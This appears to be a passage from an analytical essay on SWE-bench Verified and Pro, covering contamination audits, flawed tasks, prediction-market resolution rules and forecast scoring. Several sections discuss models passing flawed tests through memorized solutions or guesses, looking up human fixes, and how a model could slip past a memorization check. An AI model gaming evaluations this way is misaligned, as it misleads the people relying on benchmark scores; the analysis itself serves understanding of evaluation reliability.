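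- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library. In the patch that OpenAI prints, these are lines that the human fix deleted.

The Claude example is the weakest. Those lines appear in any older copy of Astropy and in the code a model receives when it attempts the task. GPT-5's question also described the change. Claude had clearly seen Astropy's code in training, but the example doesn't establish that it had seen the solution.

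OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks produced strong evidence for each model. It also warns that the three models probably differ in capability, so the results can't be used to rank the companies by contamination. The audit establishes that some solutions had reached the models, but it doesn't show whether there were enough of them to explain a score of 95%.

### The calculation

If the 82 flawed tasks reject every correct solution, a system can pass at most 418 of the 500 tasks, or 83.6%. The record in February 2026 was 80.9%, so this limit seemed to explain why progress had slowed, but six weeks later Claude Mythos Preview exceeded it by about ten points. A forecaster who had accepted the limit would have put the chance of a 95% score near zero.

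A system that scores 95% fails 25 tasks. Even if all 25 are among the 82 flawed tasks, it has passed the other 57, or 70% of the flawed tasks. The real share is probably higher, because the system is likely to fail some sound tasks too. If it solves 98% of the sound tasks, it must pass about 80% of the flawed ones to reach 95%.

A Hacker News reader noticed the conflict in April. The reader assumed the audit covered 19.1% of the benchmark, the share that the best model was then failing, and calculated that about 11% of all tasks were flawed. That was more than the roughly 6% that Mythos Preview had failed. The audit actually covered 27.6% of the benchmark, which makes the conflict larger.

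The conflict nearly disappears under Epoch AI's earlier estimate that 5 to 10% of the tasks are faulty. For that estimate, Brand and Denain found 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved. They checked 40 of these by hand and judged 14 invalid, or 35%. Applying that rate to all 85 gave an error rate of about 6% for the benchmark. Including tasks that only one or two of the systems had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

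| Estimate | Flawed tasks | Score if a system fails only these | Flawed tasks passed at 95% | Flawed tasks passed at 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's audit | 82 | 83.6% | At least 57 | At least 67 |
| Epoch AI, upper end | 50 | 90% | At least 25 | At least 35 |
| Epoch AI, lower end | 25 | 95% | Possibly none | At least 10 |

At the lower end, a system could score 95% without passing any flawed tasks only if it solved every sound one. Under all three estimates, Claude Opus 5 must have passed some flawed tasks to score 97%.

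The two organizations examined different sets of tasks, but this doesn't seem to explain the gap between their estimates. If Epoch AI's rate of 35% held for OpenAI's 138 tasks, 48 of them would be flawed, which is close to the upper end of Epoch AI's range. OpenAI's reviewers rejected a larger share of the tasks they reviewed. With six or more engineers on each task, they had more chances to notice a problem, and they may also have judged fairness more strictly.

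Brand and Denain judged the tasks strictly, however. They counted one as invalid because its issue describes a failure with negative hours, while the tests also check negative minutes. A careful programmer might well have handled both. Epoch AI has since labelled the benchmark "Flawed" without changing its estimate.

### How a model can pass a flawed task

OpenAI emphasizes memory as the explanation. If the 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are all among the 82, passing them would raise the maximum from 83.6% to 89.8%. A model would still need to pass at least 26 more tasks to reach 95%.

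In tests by Vals AI, seven models from five companies scored 95% or higher, so the result can't be due to something only Anthropic did. Memorization could explain this pattern, since the fixes are public and every company can train on them, but they were just as public when the companies trained their earlier models. With the same scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.2%, although Kaliaperumal dates their releases about three months apart. If memorization caused that jump, the newer model must have been trained on or memorized much more of the same material.

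Anthropic also looked for memorization in Claude Mythos Preview's patches. A Claude model estimated the probability that each patch came from memory, and a simpler program looked for copied comments. Anthropic removed suspicious tasks from the scores of all the models compared and concluded that memorization did not explain the improvement. Some readers on Hacker News found this persuasive. But the method works best when a model copies recognizable code. A model that remembered only the name `get_annotation` and wrote the function itself could probably escape detection.

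A model might also guess what the tests require. One commenter in the same discussion had found Claude good at adopting a project's naming style. This could help in the Pylint task, where the tests import `get_annotation` from a file that also contains `get_visibility`. A model that follows that pattern has a reasonable chance of choosing the right name. In the SymPy task, a model that repaired the whole function could pass the tests for all three problems even with no information about them.

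Programmers who join an existing project need to be good at this kind of guessing. But it makes the score harder to interpret, since SWE-bench is supposed to measure whether a model can fix the issue it is given.

Other commenters suspected cheating. One suggested that Anthropic might run the benchmark thousands of times and publish the best result, but Anthropic's 95% scores are averages of five trials. A model could also look up the human fix instead of remembering it. Epoch AI guards against this in its own tests by cutting off network access and deleting the project's history after the issue.

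Finally, the audit may count too many tasks. OpenAI's category includes "extremely difficult" tasks as well as impossible ones, and o3 may have solved some of them in a few of its 64 runs. Vals AI's results also suggest an overcount. At most 11 tasks were solved by neither Claude Opus 5 nor DeepSeek V4 Pro, so at least 71 of OpenAI's 82 flawed tasks were solved by at least one of them, whether through memory, guesswork or skill.

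The audit's count may still be a fair estimate of how many tasks have tests that can reject correct solutions. But it was a poor guide to the highest possible score, because a system can still pass an unfair test. A forecaster asking whether any system would reach 95% needed to know how many tasks no system could pass, which is a much smaller number. The published scores don't show how much of the difference comes from memory and how much from good guesses. Comparing the leading models' patches for the 82 tasks with the human fixes would help, especially where a model used a name that nothing in the project suggests.

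### The first score of 95%

Anthropic appears to have reported the first qualifying score. On 9 June 2026, it reported 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 and 95% for Claude Fable 5 in the models' joint system card. Both figures are averages over five trials, which fits the market's requirement of "average accuracy". The Fable 5 score includes tasks that its safeguards may have redirected to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but the market's question is about an AI system and doesn't require a single model.

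The score meets the threshold, but a system card is neither a peer-reviewed paper nor a leaderboard entry. The market's first kind of evidence is also awkward, because arXiv doesn't carry out peer review, though a paper posted there may have passed review at a journal or conference. Kaliaperumal's August arXiv preprint lists three scores of 95% or more from Vals AI, including 95.0% for Fable 5, but a strict resolver would want evidence that someone had reviewed the paper.

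An official leaderboard entry may be even harder to obtain. According to SourcePulse's *experiments by SWE-bench*, since 18 November 2025 the Verified leaderboard has accepted submissions only from academic teams and research institutions with open-source methods and peer-reviewed publications. That rules out an ordinary submission from Anthropic. The benchmark's makers also run their own tests of language models with a minimal scaffold, as the SWE-bench website explains, so a commercial model could still appear there. Willison reports that Claude Opus 4.5 was the top model in those tests in February 2026.

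Princeton's HAL leaderboard is less promising. In July 2025 it listed only three results for the full set of 500 tasks, and the best was 38%.

The phrase "or another credible source" probably keeps the market resolvable. It is more naturally read as including trustworthy outside leaderboards. Because it appears among the examples of official leaderboards, though, a strict reader could argue that it covers only other places that publish official entries. Vals AI ran all 500 tasks itself and put Fable 5 at exactly 95.0%, or 475 tasks. One fewer would have left Fable 5 below the threshold, but Claude Opus 5 passed the threshold by ten tasks in July.

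On any of these readings, the best-supported answer is 2026. Even a resolver who insists on a peer-reviewed paper should reach the same answer if a 2027 paper confirms a 2026 score, because the market is about when a system first recorded the score. Contamination doesn't change the answer, because the market has no rule like AI Digest's for adjusting contaminated scores.

The market's description assumes that Verified contains no ambiguous or unsolvable issues and that a system scoring 95% can work reliably in unfamiliar code. The audit contradicts the first assumption and casts doubt on the second, since models have evidently been trained on at least some of this code. The market can therefore resolve clearly, but the result means less than its author expected.

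When OpenAI stopped publishing Verified scores, it urged other developers to do the same. Accordingly, Anthropic's June comparison has no Verified score for GPT-5.5, though it includes one for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kaliaperumal lists 85.1% for GPT-5.5 as OpenAI's own figure, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's decision. The 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from Vals AI, so if that had been the first model to pass 95%, resolving the market would have required an outside tester's result.

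Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models either. If the record had still been 94% in September, traders would have been waiting for a higher score from Anthropic, another laboratory that still published its results, or an academic team with access to a strong enough model.

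## SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, and rules for a benchmark that is withdrawn

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores on 23 February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation on 8 July, 135 days later. Anyone who had moved a forecasting question to Pro on OpenAI's advice then had a question about a second benchmark that OpenAI no longer trusted.

In February, OpenAI called Pro "not perfect" and reported some contamination, though the cases were rarer and milder than in Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research group, also moved its public dashboard to Pro because the best models were nearing the maximum possible scores on older benchmarks.

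Warnings about Pro appeared before July. Ganhotra notes that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April, it put an asterisk beside the model's Pro score and mentioned evidence of memorization. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had also dropped Pro by the time of the retraction. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company had found that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

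### How Pro differs from Verified

Pro comes from Scale AI, a company that produces training data and tests for AI developers. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes 1,865 tasks from 41 software projects, divided into three sets:

- 731 public tasks, which Scale uses for its main leaderboard
- 858 held-out tasks, which Scale keeps for its own future tests
- 276 private tasks, from 18 unpublished codebases that belong to startups

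SWE-bench Pro is scored like SWE-bench, with hidden tests for the change and for existing features. Its tasks are larger, with reference solutions that change an average of 107 lines across four files, compared with about 33 lines in SWE-bench Full. Its public set includes tasks in Go, TypeScript and JavaScript as well as Python, the only language in SWE-bench Verified.

To discourage companies from training on the public tasks, Scale took them from projects with copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. OpenAI's reviewers had discarded vague issues when they made Verified, but Scale kept them and had people write a problem statement and a list of requirements for each task, meant to supply whatever a programmer needed to pass the tests.

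### From 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-bench Pro's public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had taken about 20 months to rise from 33.2% to 93.9%.

Some of the rise on Pro came from changes in how people ran the test. The 23.3% is Scale's early result for GPT-5, and Scale's current leaderboard lists the same model at 41.8% with high reasoning effort. Scale ran some models with a cost limit and at most 50 turns, and others with no cost limit and up to 250 turns, which may explain much of the difference. If so, almost a third of the 57-point rise did not come from newer models.

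Anthropic measured the 80.3% with its own setup. Agentpedia attributes that figure to Claude Mythos 5 and lists 80.0% for Claude Fable 5, while The Decoder attributes the 80.3% to Fable 5.

The record score on SWE-bench Pro depends on the source. The top score on Scale's leaderboard in October 2026 was 61.5%, well below 80%. It came from Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, and the leaderboard had no results for the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Pro*, which collects scores that developers publish, lists 93.0% for Claude Fable 5.2, dated 9 November.

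### What the audit found

OpenAI started with an automated filter that examined each task's instructions, its tests and models' attempts to solve it. The filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Two separate reviews then covered the flagged tasks:

- AI agents investigated each task several times, with access to the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set.
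- Five experienced software engineers examined each task. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. It is a share of the whole public set, unlike the 59.4% in OpenAI's audit of Verified.

The broken tasks had four main kinds of flaw: tests that require details the instructions don't mention, instructions that leave out requirements, instructions that point to the wrong behaviour, and tests that check too little. MorphLLM, which sells tools for coding agents, describes a user's report of a contradictory task from Navidrome, a music server. The written requirements call for returning an empty value, but the test passes only if the returned value has the ID "1", so a model that follows the instructions fails.

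Even if 30% of the tasks are broken, a score above 70% may be possible, because a broken task may have weak tests that make it too easy to pass. For example, if the instructions ask for a way to register without an email address but every test supplies an email address, a patch that leaves out the new feature could still pass.

The agent review flagged weak tests in 4.1% of the public set, or about 30 tasks, and the engineers flagged them in 9.4%, or about 69. If those tasks have no other flaw, that leaves about 170 or 180 tasks that might reject a correct solution.

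| Review | Broken tasks | Maximum if all of them are impossible | Maximum if tasks with weak tests are passable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents and a researcher | 200 | 72.6% | 76.7% |
| Software engineers | 249 | 65.9% | 75.4% |

Even the higher figures are not real limits, because a model can pass an unfair test by guessing well or by remembering the solution, as with Verified. Anthropic had reported 80.3% a month before the retraction. If the later 93.0% also refers to the public set, which Anthropic doesn't specify, Claude Fable 5.2 failed only about 51 tasks and must have passed at least 149 of the 200 in the shorter list.

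Ganhotra notes that OpenAI didn't publish its label for each task, so nobody outside OpenAI can simply remove the broken tasks and recalculate the scores. Scale released a repaired version, SWE-bench Pro V2, on 22 September. According to MorphLLM, V2 has 642 validated public tasks. If Scale made it only by removing tasks from the original set, it removed 89, far fewer than OpenAI considered broken.

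The name "SWE-bench Pro" is now almost as ambiguous as "SWE-bench" was in 2024. Scale has two versions, and LLM Reference also lists scores from Alibaba's Qwen team on a third set of tasks, which the team itself corrected.

### A market on the top Pro score

Manifold's *Top SWE-Bench Pro score by Jan 1, 2027?* asks for the highest score on Scale's public leaderboard on that date. The best score was 43.6% in October 2025, when the creator wrote the description. By May 2026, the market had 15 traders and these prices:

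| Score | Price |
|---|---|
| 40–49% | 1.7% |
| 50–59% | 3% |
| 60–69% | 3% |
| 70–79% | 10% |
| 80–89% | 39% |
| 90–100% | 44% |

Traders therefore put more than 80% of the probability on a score of at least 80%. By developers' own figures, a model reached that score months before the deadline. But the market resolves on Scale's leaderboard, and MorphLLM found on 24 October that the leaderboard had not changed since 9 July. Unless Scale adds a higher score before the deadline, the winning range will be 60–69%, to which traders had given a 3% probability.

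One trader argued in the comments that the market was far too optimistic, because GPT-5.4 had gained only about two points over GPT-5.2 in three months. Developers then reported much higher scores than the trader expected, but the trader may still make money if Scale never tests the newer models.

The rules don't cover what happens if Scale withdraws the benchmark or replaces its tasks. If V2 replaces the current version on the leaderboard in December, the resolver will have to decide whether "the official SWE-Bench Pro public dataset leaderboard" includes V2.

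### What AI Digest asked for 2026

AI Digest's survey for 2026 closed on 25 January, according to AI Futures Project, about a month before OpenAI abandoned Verified. The survey's software engineering question was not about either benchmark. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* copies that question and its rules.

METR is a research organization that tests AI systems on tasks of different lengths. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds about half the time. The survey asked how quickly this figure would double. The organizers take the models that set a record when they came out, going back 12 months from the latest record, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of their time horizons:

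doubling time = ln 2 / slope of the line

For example, if the time horizon rises steadily from 4 hours 49 minutes to 19 hours over a year, it grows by a factor of about 3.9. That is almost two doublings, so the doubling time is about six months.

A time horizon has no maximum like 100%, which removes one of the problems with Verified. But METR still has to find tasks long enough to measure it, which worried several traders. Under the rules, if METR releases "a clear successor with comparable difficulty" for tasks of the same length, the question will use the new version. Eli Lifland, who helped run the 2025 survey, has the final say.

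Even a planned replacement can change the answer to a forecasting question. One trader noted that METR's updated test, Time Horizon 1.1, raised the figures for late 2025. That makes growth in 2026 look slower, because it is measured from a higher starting point.

The method would also work if METR stopped publishing results. A trader calculated that if there were no new measurements after Claude Opus 4.6, the organizers could use the seven record-setting models from the year before that release and get 3.7 months. That figure would follow the rules but mostly reflect progress in 2025.

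### Fallback clauses in other markets

Many questions on AI leaderboards include rules for what happens if the source disappears. In Polymarket's *Will any AI model reach ___ Coding Arena Score by December 31?*, traders bet on ratings from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. If the leaderboard is down at the deadline, the market resolves once it is back. If the leaderboard is permanently unavailable, the market resolves No.

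That rule is easy to apply, but it favours people who bet on No. Suppose a model passes the required rating in November, and the site closes permanently in December before anyone has resolved the market. Those who bet on No could claim to have won.

Accrue's *Which company will have the best AI model for coding* has almost the same rules for LiveBench, another set of coding tests, except that it resolves on "another resolution source" if the leaderboard disappears. The rules don't name one, so traders couldn't know in advance whether the resolver would choose, say, Arena or SWE-bench. This is a big gap for a group of markets with $4.4 million in trading. LiveBench stayed online, and the market resolved to OpenAI.

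Manifold's *EOY 2025* market is about whether the best openly available model would come within 50 rating points of the best closed one on coding. It resolves at 50% if LMSys, as Arena was then known, "ceases to exist or to evaluate models", so a share on either side pays half as much as a winning share would have. Its creator also proposed following any later version of the coding leaderboard if nobody objected, though a new version could have changed the size of the gap.

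PaperBench tests whether AI can reproduce research papers. From the start, Manifold's *Will SotA on PaperBench (Code-Dev) surpass 75% in 2025?* has accepted scores from the benchmark's maintainers, their "designated successors", or credible outside testers using the official setup. These successors would take over the same benchmark, so the clause doesn't let the maintainers move the market to a different one.

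On the day OpenAI made its announcement, a trader linked to it in Manifold's *Will Claude Sonnet 5 exceed 85% on SWE-bench verified?* and asked whether the market would resolve N/A or No if Anthropic never reported a score. The trader also asked about a renamed or updated benchmark. The market's creator answered only the second question, saying that a score on a renamed or significantly updated version would not count and the market would resolve No.

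Another trader later estimated a 10–15% risk of a No for such reasons and thought a Yes share was worth about 0.45. With a 12.5% risk, that implies about a 51% chance that the model would score above 85% if the benchmark stayed unchanged. The benchmark kept its name and its tasks. MorphLLM lists Claude Sonnet 5 at 85.2%, enough for a Yes if the resolver accepts the developer's figure.

### Would any clause have applied to Verified?

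People lost confidence in SWE-bench Verified, but anyone could still look up its scores. Its tasks and leaderboard stayed online, and Anthropic reported new scores in June. Epoch AI had upgraded its own version of the test only 11 days before OpenAI's announcement.

The next table applies each clause to a hypothetical question about whether a system will reach 90% on Verified in 2026. It also includes the contamination rule from the 2025 market on Verified.

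| Market with the clause | When it applies | What happens | Effect on the Verified question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, Arena coding rating | Source is permanently unavailable | Resolves No | None |
| Accrue, LiveBench | Source is permanently unavailable | Uses another source | None |
| Manifold, open and closed models | Source closes or stops testing | Resolves at 50% | Depends on the named source |
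| Manifold, PaperBench | From the start | Accepts outside testers | Stays on Verified |
| Manifold, Claude Sonnet 5 | Benchmark is renamed or significantly updated | New scores don't count | None |
| Manifold, METR | A comparable successor appears | Uses the successor | None, because Pro is much harder |
| Manifold, best Verified score of 2025 | Contamination raises scores substantially | Adjusts or disqualifies scores | Possibly a No |

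The 50% clause could apply if the question named a source that stopped testing. OpenAI stopped reporting its scores in February, before any model had reached 90%, so a question that relied on those scores would have resolved at 50%. By the time Vals AI stopped running the benchmark on new models, several had passed 90%, so a question that named Vals AI as its source would already have been answered.

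Only the contamination clause addresses what went wrong with Verified, and a resolver would struggle to use it because there is little basis for deciding how many tasks to disregard. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so disregarding 20 of the tasks it passed would lower its score to 89.9% and change the answer. OpenAI showed that several models knew some solutions, but it didn't test Mythos Preview or estimate how many points memorization adds. Anthropic concluded from its own check that memorization didn't explain the model's improvement.

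The fallback rules in Manifold's market on the top score of 2025 and in its 95% market cover what happens if there are no new scores or none are high enough, but not what happens if people stop trusting the benchmark.

A rule for ending a question when a benchmark loses trust would have to specify whose trust counts. OpenAI rejected SWE-bench Verified in February, but Anthropic was still publishing scores on it in June. Epoch AI labelled the benchmark "Flawed", and Vals AI archived it as saturated. The question could end if the benchmark's makers advise against using it, but it is unclear who counts as Verified's makers, because OpenAI organized the review that produced it and the academic team behind SWE-bench still ran the leaderboard.

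The platforms' general rules wouldn't have settled the matter either. A question about a score on Verified could still be resolved in 2026, so Manifold's rule on unworkable criteria didn't apply. Metaculus's rule on failed assumptions would have justified annulling it only on the reading that the question had an unstated assumption, that the score was a good measure of programming ability.

### Moving a 90% question to Pro

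Suppose someone opened that question on 1 January 2026, with a deadline of 31 December. It would have resembled Khoja's forecast in *AI and Its Consequences*, which gave an 85% probability that a frontier AI system would score over 90% on Verified by the end of August 2026. On 23 February the best score was 80.9%. After reading OpenAI's announcement, the person who opened the question would have had to decide what to do with it.

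If the author left the question unchanged, it resolved Yes on 7 April, when Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. That was 43 days after the announcement.

If the author changed "Verified" to "Pro" and kept the 90% threshold, a system needed to solve 658 of the 731 public tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 89.9% in September, just below the threshold. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.0% on 9 November, so the question still resolved Yes, but seven months later. If the author had also named Scale's leaderboard as the resolution source, the answer would be No unless a much higher score appeared there by the end of December.

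A careful author might have lowered the threshold, since Pro was clearly harder. The obvious way was to compare the two scores of one model. Claude Opus 4.5 had 80.9% on Verified and 45.9% on Scale's leaderboard for Pro. At least three simple conversions look reasonable:

- Keep the ratio between the scores. The threshold is 90 × 45.9 / 80.9, or about 51%.
- Require the same gain in percentage points. Going from 80.9% to 90% is a gain of 9.1 points, so the threshold is 55%.
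- Require the same cut in failures. Going from 19.1% failures to 10% removes about 48% of them. Removing the same share of the 54.1% failures on Pro gives a threshold of about 72%.

The top score on Scale's leaderboard is 61.5%, which gives a Yes under the first two conversions and a No so far under the third. The author would have had to choose a conversion in February, without knowing how scores on the two benchmarks would rise together.

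Switching to developers' scores changes the thresholds again. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives Anthropic's own Pro score for Claude Opus 4.5 as 51.6%. With that score, the same three calculations produce thresholds of about 57%, 61% and 75%. Claude Mythos Preview scored 77.8%, above all three.

Even with more data, scores on one benchmark don't convert to scores on the other at a fixed rate. Most of the scores below are developers' own figures, repeated by MorphLLM and CAIS. The Verified score for GPT-5.6 Sol is from Vals AI.

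| Model | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 80.4% | 60.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 64.6% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3.7 Max are half a point apart on Verified and nine points apart on Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol is slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5 on Verified but more than 15 points behind on Pro. Different scaffolds and different amounts of contamination may each explain part of this. A score of about 95% on Verified could therefore correspond to 65% or 80% on Pro.

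If we use only the Claude models, a straight line between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview matches 90% on Verified to about 71.5% on Pro, close to the threshold from the equal cut in failures. But Anthropic released both models after February, and Mythos Preview's score resolved the original question. A question writer who waited for those results would have known the answer before setting the new threshold.

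A single model's Pro score varies too much for a precise conversion. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% in the simple scaffold that CAIS uses for every model and 54.7% when CAIS ran it in OpenAI's Codex program. OpenAI reported 57.7%, and Scale lists 59.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher in the simple scaffold, at 56.7%, than the 53.4% that Anthropic reported. Opus 4.6 is therefore ahead of GPT-5.4 in CAIS's results but behind it in the developers' figures.

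The author could also have annulled the question in February. That would have avoided an arbitrary conversion but cancelled a question that was about to get a clear answer under its original rules.

| Decision on 23 February | Using developers' scores | Using outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Keep Verified at 90% | Yes, on 7 April | Yes, in Vals AI's tests |
| Move to Pro at 90% | Yes, on 9 November | No so far, on Scale's leaderboard |
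| Move to Pro at a converted threshold | Yes, by April | Yes or No, depending on the conversion |
| Annul | No answer | No answer |

An author who had moved the question to Pro at 90% would have faced the same decision on 8 July, while the question was still open. This time OpenAI recommended no replacement. It hoped others would build new benchmarks, with tasks written by experienced software developers specifically for testing AI.

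## How early resolution, substitution and annulment change forecasters' scores

A question writer's decision to keep a question, move it to another benchmark or cancel it also determines which forecasters score well. Someone who was right about SWE-bench Verified could get a good score if the question is kept, a very poor one if it is moved, and none if it is cancelled.

### Logarithmic and Brier scores

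A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best score on average by reporting what they believe. The most obvious rule, a score equal to the probability someone gave to what happened, isn't proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses the example of a fair die. A forecaster who honestly reports a 17% chance of a six expects to score 0.72 under this rule, but could expect 0.80 by reporting 5%.

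The two best-known proper rules for yes/no questions are:

Brier score = (f − o)²

logarithmic score = ln p

In the Brier score, f is the forecast probability of Yes, and o is 1 if the answer is Yes and 0 if it is No. Lower scores are better. In the logarithmic score, p is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened, so an 80% forecast of Yes has p = 0.8 if the answer is Yes and p = 0.2 if it is No. Higher scores are better, up to a maximum of 0.

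Brier and logarithmic scores differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. A Brier score can't be worse than 1, but a logarithmic score has no lower limit. A forecaster who is wrong at 99% confidence gets a logarithmic score of −4.6, and one who is wrong at 99.9% gets −6.9. Metaculus prefers the logarithmic score because it is more sensitive to forecasts below 10% or above 90%, and Metaculus particularly wants to forecast unlikely events with large consequences.

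Metaculus converts the logarithmic score into two others. For a yes/no question, they are:

Baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

Peer score = 100 × (ln p − the average of ln p for the other forecasters)

The Baseline score compares a forecast with a coin flip. A forecast of 50% gets 0, and complete confidence in the right answer would get 100. The Peer score compares a forecast with everyone else's, and the Peer scores on a question always add up to zero.

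Manifold doesn't use a scoring formula. A correct share pays one unit, and a trader's profit is that payout minus the price.

Suppose only Ada and Ben forecast a question. Ada gives Yes an 80% chance and Ben gives it 30%. On Manifold they bet against each other: Ada buys 100 Yes shares at 0.60 and Ben buys 100 No shares at 0.40. In each cell of the table, Ada's result comes first.

| Measure | Yes | No | Annulled |
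|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline score | 67.8 and −73.7 | −132.2 and 48.5 | No score |
| Peer score | 98.1 and −98.1 | −125.3 and 125.3 | No score |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.04 and 0.49 | 0.64 and 0.09 | No score |
| Manifold profit | 40 and −40 | −60 and 60 | 0 and 0 |

By their own estimates, Ada loses more than Ben if Metaculus annuls the question. Ada expects a Baseline score of 0.8 × 67.8 − 0.2 × 132.2 = 27.8, while Ben expects 11.9. Forecasts further from 50% have higher expected scores, so the forecasters who make them expect to lose more from an annulment.

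### What forecasters lose when a question is annulled

Metaculus gives no scores on annulled or ambiguous questions, so these questions change neither the sum nor the average of a forecaster's scores. A score of zero would also leave the sum unchanged, but it would pull the average towards zero.

In a tournament, annulment can redistribute prize money. Metaculus leaves annulled questions out of its competitions and divides the prizes in proportion to the square of each person's total Peer score. If two people finish with totals of 200 and 100 and everyone else is below zero, they split the prize 80% to 20%. If the leader earned 100 points on a question where the runner-up scored zero, annulling that question leaves both with 100 points, and each gets half the prize. Once Metaculus has announced the winners, a corrected resolution normally doesn't change the prizes.

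When a Manifold market resolves N/A, which only moderators and staff can do, the site reverses every trade. Traders get back what they spent, but anyone who sold shares at a profit has to return it. Someone who bought 100 Yes shares at 0.20 and sold them at 0.60 loses the 40 units they gained. If they have spent the money on other markets, their balance can go below zero.

The refund doesn't compensate traders for the time their money was tied up, and Manifold warns moderators and staff about this. A resolver can avoid a full cancellation by choosing a percentage between Yes and No. At 50%, Ada loses 10 units and Ben gains 10.

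### When cancellation depends on the outcome

If annulment is more likely after one outcome than the other, it isn't neutral, even though nobody wins. Forecasters should take this into account before the question ends.

Suppose a forecaster thinks a system has a 60% chance of reaching some level on a benchmark. If a system reaches it, there is a 10% chance that the normal way of resolving fails and a fallback clause applies. If no system reaches it, the chance is 50%, perhaps because laboratories stop publishing scores on a benchmark where they make little progress. This gives four possibilities:

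| Outcome | Normal resolution | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 |
| No | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |

The fallback therefore applies with a total probability of 0.26. The best forecast depends on what the clause does.

With annulment, the forecaster's best report is about 0.73, because only the normal resolutions affect the score. If the forecaster reports r, the expected logarithmic score is 0.54 ln r + 0.20 ln(1 − r), which is highest when 0.54 / r = 0.20 / (1 − r), so r = 0.54 / 0.74, or about 0.73. The Brier score gives the same answer. On Manifold, a Yes share bought at price c earns 1 − c with probability 0.54 and loses c with probability 0.20, so the expected profit is zero when c is also about 0.73.

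If the fallback is to resolve the question at 50%, a Yes share pays 1 with probability 0.54 and 0.50 with probability 0.26, so its fair price is 0.54 + 0.13 = 0.67. A forecaster's best report would also be 0.67 under a logarithmic score that treated the fallback as half a Yes and half a No.

Under a default-No rule, the question resolves Yes only if a system reaches the level and the resolver can confirm it the normal way. The probability of that is 0.54, which is both the best forecast to report and the fair price.

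All three forecasters agree that the chance of reaching the level is 60%, but none of them should report it. For annulment, the general formula is:

r = q(1 − a) / [q(1 − a) + (1 − q)(1 − b)]

Let q be the probability of Yes, a the chance of annulment if the outcome is Yes, and b the chance if it is No. If a and b are equal, they cancel out and the best report is q. For example, if q is 60% and the chance of annulment is 26% either way, the forecaster should report 60%. With the same 26% chance of a default No instead, the best report would fall to 44%, and with resolution at 50% it would fall to 57%. Annulment is therefore the best of these fallbacks if the reason for it is unrelated to the answer. An essay on Manifold uses examples to reach nearly the same rule, that N/A should be equally likely in every world the market is about.

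The distortion is greatest when a clause annuls the question only if no system ever reaches the level. Then a = 0 and b = 1, and the formula gives r = q / q = 1. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% gets the best expected score by reporting as close to 100% as the site allows, which is 99.9% on Metaculus, because they will either get credit for a correct forecast or get no score. On Manifold, a trader who bought a Yes share at any price below 1 would either make a profit or get a refund.

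A small chance that the question resolves No reduces the incentive to overstate the probability but doesn't remove it. Suppose a forecaster thinks a system has a 10% chance of reaching the level, and that if it falls short, the resolver has a 5% chance of entering No instead of annulling. The forecaster's best report is still 69%.

Metaculus warns that questions which can realistically end only in Yes or annulment are biased and create bad incentives. Its annulled question on 97.5% had this problem if its text gave no condition for a No. Manifold's 95% market has a milder version, because it resolves N/A if no system qualifies before 2033. Someone who gives 2026 a 45% chance, later years 15% and "never" 40% should value a 2026 share at 0.45 / 0.60, or 0.75, because "never" would resolve N/A.

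According to a commenter on Manifold, moderators deliberately chose such a rule for a market on the 2024 US presidential election. Its list of candidates didn't include Kamala Harris, and nobody could add her after Joe Biden withdrew. The moderators decided that the market would resolve N/A only if Harris won. For a trader who gave Donald Trump a 50% chance, Harris 49% and everyone else 1%, a Trump share was then worth 0.98.

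Annulment can also be useful. Metaculus annuls conditional questions, such as whether one event will happen if another does, if the condition fails. The best report is then the probability of Yes given that the condition holds, which is what the question is meant to measure. Forecasters know the condition from the start, whereas few people who forecast a benchmark score think their forecast applies only if the leaderboard is still running.

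A proposal on Manifold would let people trade the chance of cancellation by adding N/A shares, which pay if the market is cancelled, to the usual Yes and No shares. In the example with a 60% chance of Yes, fair prices would be 0.54 for Yes, 0.20 for No and 0.26 for N/A. By default, the site would show only the balance between Yes and No, which is still 73%, but anyone could look up the 26% chance of cancellation. One drawback is that people with N/A shares would have a reason to argue for cancellation. At one point, traders gave the proposal a 7% chance of adoption by the end of 2025.

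### How early resolution shortens the scored period

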